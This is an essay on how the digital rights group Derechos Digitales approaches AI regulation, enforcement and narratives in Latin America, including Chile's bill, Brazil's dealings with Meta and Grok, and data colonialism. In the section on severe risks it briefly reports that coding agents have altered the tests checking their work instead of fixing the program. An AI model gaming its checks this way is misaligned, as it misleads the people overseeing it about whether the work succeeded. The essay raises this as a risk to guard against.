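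One objection is that existing laws can work well if someone enforces them. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority didn't need an AI law to suspend a new Meta privacy policy that allowed the company to use personal data for AI. It lifted the suspension the following month, after Meta promised to give Brazilians a way to exercise consent. But Colombia also has a data protection law modelled on Europe's, and Meta offered Colombians no such choice. Mantilla and Camacho attribute the difference to the size of each country's market. If they are right, a small country may also struggle to enforce an AI law, even a well-written one.

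Derechos Digitales then argues that rules must be binding. Mantilla and Camacho found that public bodies were not complying with Chile's voluntary recommendations on algorithmic transparency, and they found the same for Colombia's binding directive. The directive was only five months old at the time, so compliance may improve, but the comparison does not yet show that binding rules work better.

This supports the worry about copying European law. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* notes that many Latin American regulators lack the European Union's resources, and that complex rules could burden small firms and slow the adoption of useful AI in health care or agriculture. Smart and Montori warn against passing superficial laws where institutions are weak, but they also warn that weak institutions make AI more harmful. Their argument supports strengthening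 regulators more than leaving AI unregulated.

Derechos Digitales acknowledges much of the enforcement problem. Mantilla and Camacho expect foreign companies to resist future AI laws as they already resist data protection laws. In January 2026, Brazilian authorities told the social network X to fix its chatbot Grok, which hundreds of users had used to create deepfakes of women and children. X's Brazilian company replied that it had no legal connection to the US company that runs the network. Chile's bill may face a similar difficulty because, according to CNN Chile's outline, it applies to national companies and to foreign ones domiciled in Chile.

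The organisation also wants AI systems checked before they can do harm. Its most specific demand concerns the courts, where judges in several countries have pasted text from ChatGPT into rulings. Mantilla and Camacho call for a moratorium on new AI systems in the judiciary until states have regulated them from a human rights perspective. Where rules are still missing, they want each tool's effects on human rights and data protection assessed before a court uses it, and the tool banned from the courts if the results are unfavourable.

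A risk-based law can require such assessments without putting rights first. In *Gobernanza global de la IA*, González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) found that risk-based laws usually mention human rights but often make them secondary. A company can meet a duty to manage risk by keeping good records, but a person refused a benefit needs a right to an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

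The main objection to advance checks is Lincolao's argument about investment and innovation. Such checks cost money and cause delay, and they may keep useful products out of a small market such as Chile. José Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer quoted by the International Bar Association, sees the US model as less rigid and better at directing resources to the greatest real risks. The argument is serious, but its strength depends on how much investment Chile would lose, and the European-style bill puts its heaviest duties on only some systems. Ambrosy also notes that the bill includes sandboxes and measures for small and medium-sized firms.

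The organisation replies mostly by pointing out who benefits from the argument. Mantilla and Camacho say that Brazilian legislators took up the fear of losing investment after meeting lobbyists. In *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*, Derechos Digitales similarly claims that companies use stories about all-powerful AI to shape regulation. But an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. A stronger reply would compare the cost of an impact assessment with the cost of a failure such as the one in Brazil's emergency aid.

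## Its answer to the claim that AI is unstoppable

In *Ni destructora ni salvadora* ("Neither destroyer nor saviour"), a column for Derechos Digitales dated 2 October 2026, Nicole Solano Chavarría rejected both the story that AI will cure diseases and the story that it will destroy humanity. People who believe either story often also believe that nobody can stop AI. Solano Chavarría was a communications officer at Derechos Digitales in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

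### The column's argument

Solano writes that the large AI companies have moved from promising utopia to warning of apocalypse. She thinks the two stories are much more alike than they seem, because both present technology as having a will of its own and an inevitable future. She rejects both ideas because AI is the result of human decisions. She argues that people should ask who is developing it, what interests they have and what future they want others to imagine, rather than whether AI will end the world.

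She says the story of an "all-powerful machine" is useful to companies because it raises investors' expectations, helps companies evade responsibility, and influences regulation around the world. She also warns against describing machines as if they were human, because this affects how people understand a technology's power. She wants people to reject "fictitious panic" about the future and demand democratic governance centred on human rights and the harm AI already causes.

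Other writers in Spanish made similar arguments that autumn. López Blanco (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial* that the risk lies in the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI, and concludes that the law should regulate people rather than algorithms. Villarreal (2026) reports in *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* on experts who see distraction and marketing behind the panic.

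### Do companies gain from the story?

The shift from utopia to apocalypse is less clear than Solano suggests. The article she links to for the promises is from July 2023, and one of her links for the warnings is from May 2023, so both stories were already circulating together. The warnings don't all come from companies either. She links to reports on a UN Security Council meeting and on an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the belief that AI could kill people before 2030. The researcher was probably not trying to advertise the company by resigning.

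Her point about investment is plausible, because a machine powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to make money. But talk of catastrophe can frighten customers and lead to strict laws, so it is hard to say whether a company gains overall.

The point about responsibility is stronger. If people believe "the algorithm decided", they may not ask who chose the outdated employment register that Brazil used for its emergency aid. But companies have simpler ways to avoid responsibility, such as the legal separation X's Brazilian company invoked over Grok's deepfakes.

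The evidence from Brazil supports only part of her claim about regulation. Legislators there took up the fear of losing investment, which depends on the idea that AI will inevitably advance, with or without Brazil, but not on the idea that it could end the world.

### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Even if Solano is right that companies benefit from the story in all these ways, that doesn't show that the story is false or that future risks deserve less attention. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The company's profit is a good reason to distrust its own figures and look for independent evidence.

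The same reasoning applies to Derechos Digitales. The harms it has documented are no less real because its donors pay it to defend human rights and it deliberately tries to shape how the public sees technology. For example, its case study in *New tech, new rules*, a document on narratives about AI, describes campaigns that present surveillance as part of everyday life.

Whether the story is false depends on what "autonomous" and "inevitable" mean. Solano has a good case against the ideas that AI has its own will and that nobody can change the future. But most warnings about AI don't depend on either idea. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one, can do damage without wanting anything. People who warn of a disaster usually think that someone can prevent it, or they would have little reason to warn anyone.

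How much priority future risks deserve depends on how likely and severe the harm is, what people can do about it now, and who else is working on it. A company's motives are not evidence about any of these.

### The case for attention to severe risks

*¿Y si la inteligencia artificial termina siendo nuestro peor riesgo?*, an opinion article in Costa Rica's La Nación, starts from the familiar pattern of people adopting a technology for its benefits and examining the harm once it is everywhere. It asks whether people can anticipate the risks of AI agents before it is too late.

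Derechos Digitales uses the same reasoning when it demands human rights impact assessments before a state adopts a system. If governments should assess software before it wrongly refuses thousands of people, they should also assess more powerful systems before one does something irreversible.

A system can fail this way without having a will. Developers often train a system towards a target they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Alerta Niñez, for instance, predicts contact with child services rather than abuse. A caseworker can ignore its score, but an agent acts on its target directly. Coding agents have altered the tests that check their work instead of fixing the program. This is a minor problem in a small software project, but similar behaviour could be disastrous in an agent that controls a power grid. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but even a low probability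 can justify prevention if the loss would be large enough.

### The case for putting present harms first

Solano's side can answer this without calling future risks imaginary. Regulators have little time and money. Present harms are certain and often affect people who have little power to object, and researchers can document them, whereas a forecast about 2030 is much harder to check. A state that cannot audit a benefits database could hardly audit the most advanced AI models, so enforcing rules now also prepares it for later risks. The argument is persuasive for Latin American governments, which have far more control over their own welfare offices than over AI companies in the United States or China.

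The claim that future risks distract from present ones is weaker, at least in Latin America, where AI bills deal largely with current uses such as deepfakes, recruitment and biometric surveillance. In Chile, El Mostrador's *El falso dilema de la IA* (2026) rejects a similar choice between utopia and dystopia. It argues that people can marvel at what AI does for science and medicine while demanding effective rules against its most dangerous consequences.

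Many of the same rules would help with both concerns:

| Rule | Use against present harms | Use against severe future risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Finds outdated records before they cost someone a benefit | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
| Independent audits | Check a ministry's claims about its software | Check a developer's claims about safety |
| Incident reports | Reveal repeated errors | Reveal early signs of loss of control |
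| Clear legal responsibility | Gives victims someone to sue | Gives developers a reason to be careful |
| Right to explanation and appeal | Lets a person challenge a decision | Little use |
| Limits on the most powerful models | Little effect on a simple risk score | Could prevent the worst outcomes |

A government could adopt the first four without deciding which concern matters more. The last two need separate laws and different expertise. López Blanco's proposal to regulate people fits the rule on legal responsibility, but it is not enough when the harm is irreversible. Courts can order compensation for a wrongly refused benefit, but preventing an irreversible disaster requires limits on what a system can do.

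### Technology as a political choice

The organisation already held the view expressed in the column. Catalina Balla, its communications director, wrote in 2025 that it sees technology as "a field of dispute", not as destiny. She was introducing *Latin America in a Glimpse*, the twentieth-anniversary report by Venturini, Lara and colleagues. Venturini's chapter develops the idea.

Venturini sees the same official optimism in today's plans to promote AI for development as at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005. With few exceptions, the summit's official documents were based on the assumption that technology drives development, and they contained little about the environmental harm of producing it. In 2003, civil society groups published their own declaration, rejecting the idea that every society should move towards one future determined by digital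 technology.

Venturini's best evidence that politics can change technology comes from delivery apps. During the pandemic, couriers worked long days under the apps' arbitrary rules, and the apps could block them if something went wrong. Couriers went on strike in 2020 in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and other countries. Chile passed a law on platform work in 2022, covering social security, working hours and pay. In 2024 Mexico recognised platform workers as employees if they earn above a threshold, and Uruguay and Colombia approved similar rules in 2025. Venturini acknowledges that enforcement remains difficult.

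She also links to a report on a group of neighbours who stopped a Google data centre in Chile. Such cases show that governments and communities can change how companies use technology in their own territory, but not that any Latin American country could slow AI development elsewhere. They therefore answer only part of the claim that AI is unstoppable.

### Data colonialism and what AI depends on

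Venturini had already set out AI's material needs in the report of a 2024 workshop, Mendes (2024), *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*. In a foreword with the researchers Fernanda Bruno and Paola Ricaurte, she describes AI as statistical calculation that finds patterns and predicts behaviour. They argue that there is little "intelligent" or "artificial" about it, because it depends on:

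- databases, which often include personal data;
- large numbers of workers who classify and filter the data;
- algorithmic models that do the calculations;
- minerals, energy and water;
- public infrastructure, such as power grids, roads and telecommunications.

This is a useful account of the resources and labour AI requires, and it identifies several points where governments can intervene, such as mining permits and labour law. But it doesn't establish what AI can do. Software based on statistics can still write programs and carry out long tasks by itself.

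"Data colonialism" is the idea that companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land and resources, while control and profit go elsewhere. Lara and Venturini said in their interview with APC that Latin American civil society leads the debate on this subject. In her chapter, Venturini describes a cycle in which data leave Latin America for the North and companies use the knowledge in them to build new services, which the region may then buy.

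She cites provisions in trade agreements meant to stop governments from restricting data flows or demanding access to source code, which could make a foreign company's system harder to inspect. She also cites a World Trade Organization moratorium that has banned customs duties on electronic transmissions since 1998, and the dominance of five US companies in collecting, storing and processing data. She adds that large data centres were among the ten industries that used the most water in the United States by 2018, and that a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council identified them as a threat to the right to drinking water.

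Some of her figures need correction. She writes that each of the five companies earned more than the gross domestic product of countries such as Brazil, but her source uses the companies' market value, not their annual earnings. She also compares internet traffic of 2,426 petabytes a month in 2005 with more than 4 million petabytes in 2025, without saying what period the later figure covers. If it covers a year, traffic grew about 137-fold, not the 1,650-fold that a direct comparison suggests.

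The evidence of physical harm also covers much more than AI. Data centres store films and e-mail too. The workshop foreword cites an article on lithium and Indigenous communities in Chile to show the harm from mining, but most lithium goes into batteries, especially for electric vehicles. AI causes only part of this damage, though the affected communities have the same interest in being consulted whatever the lithium is for.

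The colonial comparison works less well for data than for minerals. Mining removes lithium from the ground, but a company that copies a person's data leaves the original in place, and users often get a service in return. Venturini's argument is about control and who profits, but she doesn't estimate how much Latin American data is worth to foreign companies.

The organisation's own case studies provide more direct evidence of dependence. Brazil's job-matching system, SINE, got its AI tools through a 2020 agreement with Microsoft. Mantilla and Camacho warn that Microsoft could influence employment policy and gain strategic data on Brazil's labour market without solid accountability, though the case doesn't prove that any value has been transferred. In Colombia, IBM's intellectual property is the main reason the public doesn't know how Fiscal Watson works, which shows how a foreign supplier's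 rights can limit scrutiny of a prosecutor's tool.

### The alternatives it supports

Derechos Digitales doesn't want Latin America to reject AI. In the *Annual Report 2024*, Lara and Venturini wrote that managing the risks of digital technologies is not enough, and that technologies must serve people "and not the other way around". Lara's chapter in the anniversary report is mainly about internet access, but he also argues there that products sold as universal often neglect the region's cultures, languages and needs.

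One alternative is to give more people a say. At the 2024 workshop, academics and activists met in Rio de Janeiro for three days to draft a regional agenda, and officials from UNESCO and the Inter-American human rights system took part. Mendes writes that the participants looked for principles for AI that serves the common good and dreamed of a world forum on technology without the large companies. Such a forum could give smaller groups more room to speak, but any agreement would still need to bind those companies.

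Derechos Digitales also studied how activists think about, use and build AI. *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024* (2024) draws on conversations with researchers, technologists and activists about education, territory and gender. One project, Datos Contra Feminicidio, follows Uruguayan media coverage of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Another, AymurAI, uses AI to help courts produce anonymised data on gender-based violence from their rulings, so that the public can see how judges treat such cases.

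These projects start from a problem a community has identified and use AI where it helps. They are good evidence that people outside large companies can shape the technology, but they are much smaller than a national benefits system. Funding is another obstacle. Lara and Venturini told APC that many of the region's technology initiatives struggle to remain sustainable.

For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, the organisation's proposals rely more on the state. In March 2026, Mantilla and Camacho proposed a moratorium on new AI in the courts, which depends on a government being able to refuse or postpone a technology. Some judges already use ChatGPT on their own initiative, which makes this harder, because a court can cancel a contract more easily than it can change its judges' habits.
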